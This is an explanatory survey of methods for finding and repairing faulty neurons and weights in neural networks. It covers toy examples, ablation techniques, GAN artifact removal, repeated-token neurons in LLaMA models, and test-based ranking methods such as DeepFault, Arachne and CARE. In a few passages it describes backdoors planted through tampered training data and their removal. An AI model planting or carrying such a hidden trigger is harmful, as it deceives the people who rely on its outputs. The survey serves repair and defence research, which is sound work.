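# Locating and repairing faulty neurons in neural networks: manual search and automated methods

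## What a faulty neuron is

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights on examples until most of the outputs are right. A trained network may still misread a handwritten digit, give a man and a woman with the same record different ratings, or, if it is a language model, repeat the same lines until it reaches its length limit.

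The usual remedy is more training, which changes most of the weights at once. Another approach is to find the few neurons or weights that produce the error and change only those. People can do this by hand, and algorithms can do it from a list of failing inputs. Since November 2026, researchers have also used language models that read and edit another network's weights.

### A network with two hidden neurons

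A neuron, or unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes on a single number, its activation. Many neurons replace a negative sum with zero before passing it on. Neurons that work in parallel form a layer, and a layer between the inputs and the output is a hidden layer.

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show what can go wrong. Its task here is "exclusive or": the output should be 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a solution from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, and the hidden layer below comes from it. With inputs x₁ and x₂ and hidden neurons A and B, the network computes:

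- A = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- B = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = A − 2B

All the weights into A and B are 1. The weight from A to the output is 1, and the weight from B to the output is −2. A forward pass is one run of this calculation from inputs to output. For the input (1, 1), the forward pass gives A = 2, B = 1 and an output of 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct.

Now suppose the weight from B to the output is −1 instead of −2. Neuron B is zero unless both inputs are 1, so the output is still correct for three of the four input pairs. On (1, 1) the output is 2 − 1 = 1, when it should be 0.

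Someone who does not know which weight is wrong could correct this error by setting the weight from x₁ to A to 0. On (1, 1), A then falls from 2 to 1 and the output is 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct. But on (1, 0), A falls from 1 to 0, and the output, which was correct, becomes wrong. Changing the weight from B to the output back to −2 corrects (1, 1) without changing the output on any other input, because B is 0 on all of them.

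| Input | Correct output | Faulty network | After setting x₁→A to 0 | After setting B→output to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With four inputs, trying every weight is easy. In a network with millions of weights, people often start from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each weight changes. On the input (1, 1), the gradient is 2 for the weight from A to the output, 1 for the weight from B to the output, and 1 for the weight from x₁ to A. Training uses the gradient of an error measure to adjust every weight a little at a time. Gradients are less reliable for locating faults. In this example, the largest value belongs to the weight from A to the output, which was not faulty.

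A fault is a part of a trained network that can be changed to remove a specified error. Whether a part is a fault depends only on the effect of changing it, not on how it came to be as it is. The weight from x₁ to A therefore counts as a fault too, even though its value never changed, but it is a much worse place to make the repair.

### Where faults come from

Many faults arise in training. The data may be sparse or unbalanced, or training may stop too early. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) considers misclassification, unfair treatment of groups, and violations of safety rules, for instance in a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Its running example is a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The network's chance of making a favourable prediction differs by 1.30 percentage points between women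 and men, which exceeds the paper's limit of 1 point, a deliberately strict one chosen for illustration.

Language models can learn wrong facts and bad habits. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, tends to fall into loops. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports that 93% of the model's answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, hit the limit of 32,768 tokens (word pieces) without reaching a result.

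People introduce other faults deliberately. An attacker who tampers with the training data can give a network a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network assign the attacker's chosen label to any input containing a certain trigger, while it handles ordinary inputs as before. Researchers also plant faults to test repair methods. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) took 42 public networks and had a language model place two or three bugs in each, changing at most 3% of the weights. The bugs move, reorder or change the sign of what the network has learned without deleting any of it, so an exact repair always exists.

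Any search that tests one part at a time can fail when the fault is a pair of bugs. In a small digit classifier, Faro and colleagues mirrored the patterns to which six first-layer neurons respond and also mixed up the order in which the next layer reads those six. Undoing only one of the bugs barely improves the score, so a search that judges each change by the score will discard a correct first step.

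Finally, a network may be sound when training ends and be damaged later. A memory error can alter a stored weight, and a program that converts a network from one file format to another can write a block of weights with its axes in the wrong order. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that when a trained vision model fails in use, the cause is usually a later change in or around the model and rarely bad weights from training. They do not count cases to support this.

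Some of the changes they study occur outside the network. Suppose that every brightness value x in an image reaches the network as 1 − x. The weights are intact, but changing them can still remove the error. A first-layer neuron that should receive w·x now receives w·(1 − x). Since w·x = w − w·(1 − x), reversing the sign of the weight and adding w as a constant restores the correct value. The first layer therefore counts as faulty by the definition above, although the cause is in the image pipeline. An engineer with access to the pipeline would fix the problem there.

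The origin of a fault matters most for testing. When researchers plant a fault or corrupt a network themselves, they can compare it with the undamaged network. If they put a bug directly in the weights, they also know which weights changed. Someone who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and the target label, but not which weights encode them, because training determines that. When a network learns a fault in training, nobody has a copy of the same network without the error.

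Even when the correct repair is known, whoever does the repair may be unable to achieve it. Flipping a flipped block of weights again restores it exactly. But if a conversion has reset the averages that some layers store from training, new images yield only an approximation of the lost numbers. For each type of fault they use, Li and colleagues therefore build a reference repair from full knowledge of the damage. It restores the lost performance to within 1%, with one exception at 93%. A failed repair in their tests therefore doesn't show that the task was impossible in principle, though the repairer may have lacked information that the reference repair used.

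Bugs in training code are a separate subject, because a programmer fixes them by correcting the code and training again. The methods discussed here start from trained weights. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes repairing a program from repairing a model.

### Finding, changing and measuring

The work involves two tasks, localisation and repair. Localisation means finding the neurons, weights or other parts that produce an error. Repair means changing a located part to remove the error while preserving the rest of the network's behaviour. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. In the tiny network, a person might correctly suspect neuron B but still set its outgoing weight to a wrong value.

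Sun and colleagues include both aims in their definition of repair, which is to construct a network that has the desired property and whose predictions differ from the old network's on as few inputs as possible. In practice they measure the second aim by the difference in accuracy, which is a looser test. Zeroing the weight from x₁ to A changed two of the four outputs but left accuracy at 75%.

This is why studies of repair need several measures. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network handles correctly. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs that are right after the repair. A negative flip is an input that the network handled correctly before the repair and gets wrong after it, and the negative flip rate is the number of such inputs divided by all test inputs. The three are tied together:

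accuracy after = accuracy before + (error rate before × repair rate) − negative flip rate

For the edit to the weight from x₁ to A, this gives 75% + (25% × 100%) − 25% = 75%, so the network is no better than before, even though the repair rate is 100%.

The same thing happens with real methods. You and colleagues tested 16 of them, among them INNER, which looks for neurons that contribute to wrong outputs and adjusts their weights. On a digit classifier with 97.9% accuracy, INNER corrected 21.9% of the errors, but accuracy fell by about 1.3 points. The test set had 5,000 images, so the repair fixed roughly 23 and must have broken close to 90. (The formula printed for the repair rate divides by all test inputs. That cannot be what they computed, since only 2.1% of the inputs were wrong to begin with.)

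Where an undamaged network exists for comparison, a further measure is available. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that a repair wins back:

recovery = (repaired − faulty) / (original − faulty)

In an example from Faro and colleagues, a classifier's score fell from 71% to 12% after bugs were inserted, then rose to 49% after a repair. The recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12) = 37/59, or 63%. Recovery is negative if a repair lowers the score further, and exceeds 100% if it raises the score above the original. In the tiny network, changing the x₁-to-A weight to 0 gives a recovery of zero, while changing the B-to-output weight to −2 gives 100%.

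Recovery can be compared across different tasks, such as labelling images and transcribing speech, but researchers still have to decide how much recovery counts as a repair. Li and colleagues require at least 80% and Faro and colleagues at least 75%, so their success counts are not quite comparable. The formula also needs an original score, so it does not apply to most faults learned in training. For those, researchers have to use accuracy, repair rate and negative flips instead.

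Recovery also measures a network's behavior rather than its weights. If A and B swap places in the tiny network and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same. A repair can therefore be complete without returning each weight to its old position.

These numbers mean little unless they are measured on inputs that were not used in the repair. You et al. found published methods that used part of the test set to make the repair or to choose among candidate repairs, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

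### Can an error sit in a few neurons?

The discussion so far assumes that a small part of the network causes the fault. This is true by construction in the tiny network, but it is only a hypothesis for a large trained network, and repair methods differ in how far they rely on it. According to You and colleagues, methods that retrain the whole model assume that the fault came from the data, others assume that it came from a poorly learned layer, and neuron-level methods assume that it came from particular ill-trained neurons.

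Sun and colleagues, who work at the level of neurons, concede that all the neurons in a network could easily be jointly responsible for a wrong decision. They argue, however, that holding every neuron responsible gives no guidance on what to change. This is a good reason to look for a small set of responsible neurons, but not evidence that one exists. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, in which case changing it affects more than the error.

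The loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B provide some evidence. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to improve the small model's mathematics without using gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. Barry then chose the changes with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, and got a similar score by changing about 16,000 weights instead of Astra's roughly 130,000. The particular change also matters. In Astra's early trials, an edit aimed at the loops raised accuracy on practice problems from about 9% to 33%, while a control edit in a random direction raised it to only 12.5%.

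A very small change can therefore remove a large error, but it is harder to tell whether the error arose in the weights that were changed. Astra's final edit replaced the selected weights' push toward looping with a push against it that was five times as strong. This looks more like compensating for a fault than repairing it, and the loops may well originate elsewhere in the network.

Some errors also don't seem fixable by any small change. Astra made no meaningful difference to the math performance of Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing could remove an obstacle to an ability the model already had but could not add a new one.

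## Searching by hand: inspection and ablation

The most direct way to find a faulty neuron is to look at the inputs that make it active, guess whether it contributes to the error, and switch it off to see what happens. Details differ between studies, but the work usually follows these steps:

1. Collect outputs that are wrong in the same way, such as generated faces with a stain on the forehead.
2. For each neuron in a layer, find the inputs on which its activation is highest and look at them side by side.
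3. Form a guess. If most of a neuron's top inputs show the error, the neuron may help to produce it.
4. Ablate the neuron: replace its activation with a value that does not depend on the input, and run the network again.
5. Compare the new outputs with the originals, and with the outputs after ablating randomly chosen neurons.
6. Run inputs that have nothing to do with the error, to see what else has changed.

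People inspect the neurons before ablating them because there are too many combinations to test. Ablating each part separately takes only one evaluation per part, as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes. But an error often depends on several neurons at once, and a layer of 512 neurons contains about 4 × 10³⁵ different sets of 20.

### What to put in place of an activation

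An ablated neuron still has to output some number. Zero ablation uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of reference inputs. Resampling ablation uses the neuron's activation on another, randomly chosen input. All three remove the information the neuron carried about the current input.

They can still disagree about which neuron matters. Take the correct version of the two-neuron network from the previous section, where the output is A − 2B. Over the four inputs, A takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2, so its mean is 1. B takes the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its mean is 0.25. Setting A to zero gives the outputs 0, 0, 0 and −2 instead of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is a mean squared error of (0 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 1.5. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

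| Method | Error after ablating A | Error after ablating B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Resampling ablation (average over all draws) | 1.0 | 1.5 |

A looks more important than B under zero ablation, but less important under the other two methods. Zero ablation removes a neuron's average contribution as well as its variation from input to input, and A has a large average. Mean ablation removes only the variation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They suspected that later parts of the model rely on the average activation of earlier parts as if it were a constant, so they switched to mean ablation.

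Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways ablation does damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect people want to measure. It can also insert false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson call this second effect spoofing. To separate the two, they define optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least damage. Like the replacement values in zero, mean and resampling ablation, this constant carries no information about the input, so any further damage from those methods must come from spoofing.

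Li and Janson then ablated parts of GPT-2 small while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The parts were attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and whole blocks of neurons. For the median part, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by zero ablation was therefore due to spoofing. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a cut-down model has to keep more parts to perform well when zero ablation is used to choose which parts to remove.

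In image classifiers, however, setting neurons to their means can do more damage than setting them to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found a significant difference in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, when they switched off more and more units in networks that classify small photographs. A plausible reason is that many neurons in such networks are at zero on most inputs and rarely take their mean value. Neuron B in the tiny network is also at zero on most inputs. Setting it to 0 leaves three of the four outputs exactly right, while setting it to its mean of 0.25 makes all four wrong. For neurons whose activations cluster around one value, *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using that most common value instead.

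There is no neutral way to switch a neuron off, so a claim that a neuron is important should come with the ablation method used. A result is more reliable if it holds under two methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason.

### Visible defects in generated images

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used inspection and zero ablation to repair a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. This one generated scenes such as bedrooms and churches, but some of its pictures had obvious defects, called artifacts. Each unit in such a network applies the same weights at every position in the picture, so it produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, instead of a single number.

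Bau and colleagues examined a layer with 512 units. For each unit, they displayed the ten pictures, out of a sample of 1,000, on which it was most active, and a person flagged the units whose pictures had noticeable defects. Finding 20 such units typically took ten minutes, or little more than a second for each of the 512. They then set all 20 to zero.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better. The repair reduced the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 randomly chosen units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired picture more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random ablation. The FID scores come from 10,000 pictures on which the flagged units were highly active, not from the network's typical output, so the benefit over all pictures is probably smaller.

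The same researchers also tried automating the search. Their program generated 200,000 images, selected the 10,000 that most strongly activated each unit, and calculated an FID for each set. It then picked the 20 units with the worst scores. Only ten of these were on the hand-picked list. Yet according to *GAN Dissection*, ablating the program's 20 units brought the FID to 27.6, almost the same as the 27.14 achieved by hand, and ablating all 30 units on either list brought it to 26.1. Perhaps the ten shared units accounted for most of the improvement, or perhaps many different sets of units would have produced similar results. Ablating only the shared ten would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

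Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found weaknesses in this ranking. In a network that generates churches, the unit with the fifth-worst score turned out to produce natural-looking pictures. Their own method starts with human judgment. People labelled 2,000 generated pictures as normal or defective, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. A standard technique called Grad-CAM then produced a heatmap for each defective picture, showing which regions led the classifier to its verdict. A unit scores highly if the places where it is most active overlap with the heatmap:

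score = average over defective pictures of (area in both) / (area in either)

In the simplest version of the repair, Tousi and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring units in a single layer. A second version goes through the first six layers in turn and weakens the top 20% of units in each, with higher-scoring units weakened more. They tested both on 1,000 defective pictures from each of three networks:

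| FID (lower is better) | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective pictures, no repair | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Automatic ranking from Bau and colleagues | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Heatmap score, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Heatmap score, several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures from the same network | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

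The earlier ranking helped on churches and bedrooms but made faces worse than leaving them unrepaired. The several-layer method did best on all three, closing 94% of the gap between defective and normal pictures for churches, 64% for bedrooms and 23% for faces. Human ratings varied less between the sets. Raters relabelled 47% to 55% of the repaired pictures in each set as normal, and judged most of the rest to be improved.

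These results don't show that the program beats a person, because the table has no row for hand-picked units. Tousi and colleagues do compare the two in one case, a texture error in some churches. Neither automatic list of 20 units included all the units behind the error, so neither repair removed it. The error went away when the researchers picked 15 units by eye and ablated them. For a general clean-up, then, the program is at least as good as a person, provided that people have labelled its training pictures, but picking units by eye can still work better for a particular defect.

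Both kinds of search had side effects. As Tousi and colleagues ablated more units for one picture, a stain in the sky shrank, but the trees and the church lost quality. Their repair across several layers sometimes turned a face or removed a person's glasses along with the defect. They suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with defective pictures.

### A word repeated too many times

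In a picture, a person can see a defect and match it to the images that activate a unit most strongly. The link between a defect and a unit is less direct in a language model. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied a failure in which models such as LLaMA-2, given a prompt with a long enough run of the same word, stop repeating it and start producing unrelated text.

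Yona and colleagues got their first clue from attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Most models give a great deal of attention to the first token of any text, whatever that token is, and earlier research had linked this pattern to fluent writing. A first token that receives this much attention is called an "attention sink". The researchers noticed that repeated words attracted about as much attention as a first token. The hidden states of both, the lists of numbers that the model keeps for each token, were also unusually large.

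Researchers looked for the neurons that make the first token's hidden state large. They ranked neurons by how much each one adds to that state, then zero-ablated the top few. In LLaMA-2, this search identified two neurons in an early layer, numbers 7890 and 10411. Ablating them reduced the large values for both the first token and repeated words. The same search found one such neuron in LLaMA-1 and two each in Llama 3 and Mistral.

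These neurons are responding normally to a wrong signal from the first attention layer. In LLaMA-2, this layer mostly attends to tokens other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, which is how the layer identifies it. In a long run of one word, nearly every token that a copy can attend to is identical to it, and the layer can't distinguish this from a token standing alone. It therefore marks the copies as first tokens, and the neurons respond as they would to a real one. The neurons still count as faulty by the definition used here, because changing them removes the error, but the error starts in the attention layer.

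The repair needed more care than the search because setting neuron 7890 to zero would also have removed the sink at the real first token. The patch instead copies the neuron's activation on the second token, where it has an ordinary value, to every later token and leaves the first token's activation unchanged. This form of activation patching changes the model's computation as it runs without changing its weights.

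Yona and colleagues use sample outputs to show that the patch works, but do not report a success rate. They measured side effects more carefully, on five standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2's scores changed by between −0.18 and +0.97 points. Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points, and LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on a test of truthfulness. The researchers call the changes negligible, which seems right for LLaMA-2, but Mistral's consistent losses are harder to attribute to chance. They also concede that the patch does not fully remove the weakness, which is related to how such models process text in general.

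### What misleads the eye

Inspection rests on the idea that a neuron which responds strongly to one kind of input must matter for that kind of input. Morcos and colleagues tested a version of this idea in image classifiers. For each unit, they calculated a selectivity index from its average activation on each class of pictures:

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (highest class average + average over the other classes)

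A unit with an average activation of 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for cats has a selectivity of 1, and a unit with the same average for every class has a selectivity of 0.

They then ablated the units one by one and recorded how much the network's error on test pictures grew. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, close to zero. Many highly selective units made almost no difference. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers accounted for nearly all of that effect, and later layers showed no relationship. There was also no sign that selective units matter more in a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet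 collection.

This is a strong reason not to stop at step 3. But the experiment measured damage to the network's performance on all classes together. A unit could be essential for recognising cats, and so matter to someone fixing an error on cats, yet have little effect on a total over ten classes. Morcos and colleagues also tested only selectivity for classes, and say that selectivity for simpler features might behave differently. The inputs that excite a neuron may still be a useful clue, but these results show that the clue needs an ablation to confirm it.

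Looking at only the strongest responses causes a different mistake. Bau and colleagues asked people to describe the units of a network that generates living rooms, based on each unit's top 20 pictures. People labelled one unit "sofa". A program that examined 1,000 pictures found that the unit mostly responded to ceilings, which hardly appeared among the top 20. Such clear errors were rare: the program and the human raters came into real conflict on five units out of the 154 that both had labelled. A more common problem was that people saw no pattern. For 311 of the 512 units, no single word appeared in at least half of the descriptions. (Language models now write descriptions of neurons as well, and face some of the same difficulties.)

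### What manual work costs, and what it finds

Ten minutes for 20 units is about as fast as manual work gets. It went this quickly because anyone can spot a defective picture at a glance, and because Bau and colleagues wanted only to remove the defects. Explaining how the network produces them takes far longer.

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary", which is the indirect object. They wanted to know which of the model's 144 attention heads contribute to this answer and what each one does. They worked backwards from the output. At each stage, they replaced the activations that one head sends to the next stage with activations from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct name dropped. They then studied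 where each important head directs its attention, and designed further experiments to test their guess about its function.

The researchers found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. When the researchers replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its mean, the model kept 87% of its original preference for the right name.

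Even for one task in one small model, the account was incomplete. The researchers left out some checks for lack of time and did not study the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. The circuit should also behave like the full model when the same heads are missing from both, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Tests on random subsets raised no concern, but a search for bad cases found subsets for which the circuit and the full model differed by 87% of the original preference. Most surprisingly, ablating all the main copying heads at once reduced the preference by only 5%, because other heads took over. Programs have since automated much of this kind of search.

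The circuit also explains how the model succeeds, not where it is faulty, though Wang and colleagues did use it to predict an error. If the model works by eliminating the name that occurs twice, mentioning the other name twice should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the correct one from 0.7% to 23.4%. With a control sentence that repeated the wrong name instead, the rate was 0.4%. The researchers admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

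Other failures were already present in the model. Wang and colleagues reported that it ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of ordinary prompts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that, across all 9 million prompts that fit a set of the original templates and names, the model consistently performed poorly with certain names, including Lisa. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which counts errors differently, reports that GPT-2 small gets about one prompt in five wrong. A search for faults would have to begin with the prompts the model gets wrong, and an account of its average behaviour does little to explain those errors.

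The main strength of manual work is that a person can notice a problem that nobody has defined. In the living-room network, people agreed on descriptions for 47 units that the program could not label confidently. One of these units produced white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, like those around a widescreen film. The program could not have reported the bars because it had no category for them. The heatmap method has the same limit, because its classifier learns only from defects that people have already recognised. Tousi and colleagues first had to look through the pictures and list what counted as a defect, including missing necks, transparent churches and bedrooms without a bed.

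## Ranking neurons from passed and failed tests

Given inputs that a network gets right and inputs that it gets wrong, a program can score and rank the neurons by how closely they are tied to the failures. The idea comes from software debugging, where a tool runs a program's tests and records which lines of code each test executes. If a line runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones, the programmer reads that line first.

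Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied this to neural networks in *DeepFault*. Neurons take the place of lines of code, and a neuron counts as "executed" on an input if its activation is above a set threshold.

### Counting activations

DeepFault counts how many failing and how many passing inputs activate each hidden neuron, and turns the counts into a suspiciousness score. Two of the formulas it borrows from software debugging are called Tarantula and Ochiai. Let F be the number of failing inputs and P the number of passing inputs, and let f and p be the numbers of each on which the neuron is active. Then:

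- Tarantula = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)
- Ochiai = f / √(F × (f + p))

Tarantula compares how often a neuron is active in failed tests with how often it is active in passed tests. Ochiai combines the share of failed tests in which the neuron is active with the share of its activations that occur in failed tests.

Suppose there are 10 failing inputs and 90 passing ones. Neuron A is active on 8 of the failing inputs and 9 of the passing ones, or 80% and 10%. Its Tarantula score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, and its Ochiai score is 8 / √(10 × 17) = 0.61. Neuron B is active on everything. The table adds two less obvious cases:

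| Neuron | Active on failing inputs (of 10) | Active on passing inputs (of 90) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| B | 10 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| D | 0 | 80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Neuron C is active on only one input, and the network fails on that input. Tarantula ranks C first, while Ochiai ties it with B. The choice of formula therefore affects the ranking, and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the same for real networks. Ochiai and a third formula, Barinel, often flagged the same neurons, but Tarantula flagged different ones, particularly in convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

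Unlike a line of code, which rarely causes a failure if it never ran, a neuron can cause an error by being inactive when it should be active. Neuron D is active on most passing inputs and on no failing ones. Its inactivity might be causing the failures, yet both formulas give it the lowest possible score. The counts also don't reflect how active a neuron is, so B would get the same scores whether its activations on the failing inputs were normal or a hundred times too high.

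Eniser and colleagues tested the scores on three networks that classify handwritten digits and three that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They took pictures that a network classified correctly and altered them slightly to make the top-ranked suspicious neurons more active, but did not ablate or repair those neurons. If the neurons were badly trained, the altered pictures should cause more errors than pictures altered to excite random neurons.

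Altering pictures to target the top-ranked neurons usually lowered accuracy more than targeting random neurons. In one digit network, accuracy on the altered pictures was 13% when the alterations targeted the top ten neurons, whether ranked by Tarantula or Ochiai, and 87% when they targeted ten random neurons. In the largest photograph network, accuracy was 62% with Tarantula, 88% with Ochiai, and 91% with random neurons, so Ochiai was hardly better than chance there.

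The test shows that highly ranked neurons can strongly influence the output, but it does not show that they caused the original errors. Altering a picture also changes the activity of many neurons at once. Eniser and colleagues noticed that lower-ranked neurons often became more active too.

### Weighing failures against successes with gradients

Gradient scores use more information than a count of activations, and they can rank individual weights as well as neurons. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, give each weight two scores. One is the gradient of the error. The other is the weight's forward impact: the share of the next neuron's input that arrives through this weight, multiplied by that neuron's effect on the output. Both scores compare failing inputs with passing ones in the same way:

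score = (value on failing inputs) / (1 + value on passing inputs)

Arachne then keeps every weight that no other weight beats on both scores. If three weights score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.5), it keeps the first two and drops the third, because the second scores higher on both. In the three main image classifiers that Sohn and colleagues studied, this left an average of 8 to 14 weights for the repair step to adjust.

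An earlier version of the method, in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), used only failing inputs and only the weights into the last layer. It still repaired a single chosen error in 20% to 63% of runs, depending on the data, while choosing the weights at random never did.

Sohn and colleagues tested whether the later version of Arachne finds the right weight by adding noise to one weight until at least 0.1% of the network's outputs changed. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the altered weight ranks above another weight picked at random. Arachne scored at least 0.994 on all three classifiers. The gradient alone scored between 0.92 and 1.00, and a random order scored about 0.48.

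These scores are less impressive than they look. The classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, has about 79,400 weights. If the ranking covers all of them, an average score of 0.9945 means that roughly 440 weights rank above the altered one on average, but the repair step adjusts only about eight. Sohn and colleagues also altered only weights with above-average gradients, which makes the task easier for gradient-based methods. They acknowledge that real errors usually involve several weights.

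Nobody knows the right weights for errors learned in training, so Sohn and colleagues compared the repairs that followed from each choice. For CIFAR-10, they picked a tenth of the network's errors at random and tried to correct them by changing about 12 weights:

| Weights chosen by | Targeted errors corrected | Change in correct answers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 10.8% | −14 |
| Gradient alone | 13.6% | −103 |
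| Random choice | 1.7% | +9 |

Selecting weights by the gradient alone corrected slightly more of the targeted errors but did far more damage. Sohn and colleagues suspect that this method picks weights with little forward impact, which the repair then has to change drastically. Arachne's advantage was much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, where the network lost 17 correct answers with Arachne's selection and 20 with the gradient alone.

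Comparing gradients on failing and passing inputs may also help less than the formula suggests. In the faulty two-neuron network from the first section, the three passing inputs have no error, so their squared-error gradient is zero. Dividing by 1 + 0 changes nothing, and the weight from A to the output still ranks first even though it is sound. Similarly, a large network that classifies its passing inputs with high confidence has gradients near zero on them, so the comparison depends mostly on the forward impact.

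Gradient scores are also less useful when the failures have little in common. *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports that methods that locate and adjust weights do worse when they have to handle several kinds of misclassification together. Results from the earlier version of Arachne show why. In 30 runs on CIFAR-10's most frequent error, the method selected about five weights per run but only 86 different weights in total, so it often chose the same ones. When the failing inputs were a random mixture, it selected between five and six per run but 145 different weights in total, so the runs overlapped too little to give a consistent location to repair.

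I-REPAIR applies the same principle. According to You and colleagues, it uses gradients to find weights that influence failing inputs more than correct ones. *Repairing misclassifications in neural networks using limited data* (Henriksen, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2022) presents it for people who have some misclassified inputs but no access to the training set. The paper reports losses of accuracy up to 90% smaller than with other methods. That result is for the whole repair, so it does not show how much the choice of weights contributed.

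### Setting each neuron to a chosen value

CARE, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, measures what happens when a neuron changes. It holds one neuron at a fixed value, runs the network on many sampled inputs, and averages a measure of the misbehaviour:

causal effect of a neuron = average misbehaviour while the neuron is held at a chosen value

The user has to supply the measure. For unfairness, Sun and colleagues use the difference between the network's predictions for two people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as gender. For a backdoor, they use the network's score for the attacker's chosen label. CARE repeats the calculation for every neuron it considers and passes the top 10% to the repair step. In the 139-neuron income network from the first section, CARE sampled 12,400 inputs and selected 13 neurons in two minutes.

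Sun and colleagues understate what gradients show when they argue that CARE identifies causes whereas gradients reflect only statistical correlation. Gradients give the exact effect of a very small change. Their limitation is that a larger change, which repairs often need, may have a different effect.

To test the localisation separately, Sun and colleagues kept the repair step the same and varied how they chose the neurons. They did this for six fairness problems, three backdoors and three violations of safety rules in networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The table gives averages of their results for each kind of problem:

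| Neurons chosen by | Unfairness removed | Accuracy lost in fairness repairs | Backdoor success removed | Safety violations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effect | 62% | 1.5 points | 99% | over 99% |
| Gradient | 74% | 17.8 points | 27% | 36% |
| Random choice | 74% | 11.8 points | 6% | 24% |
| No selection (all neurons) | 68% | 20.1 points | 36% | 74% |

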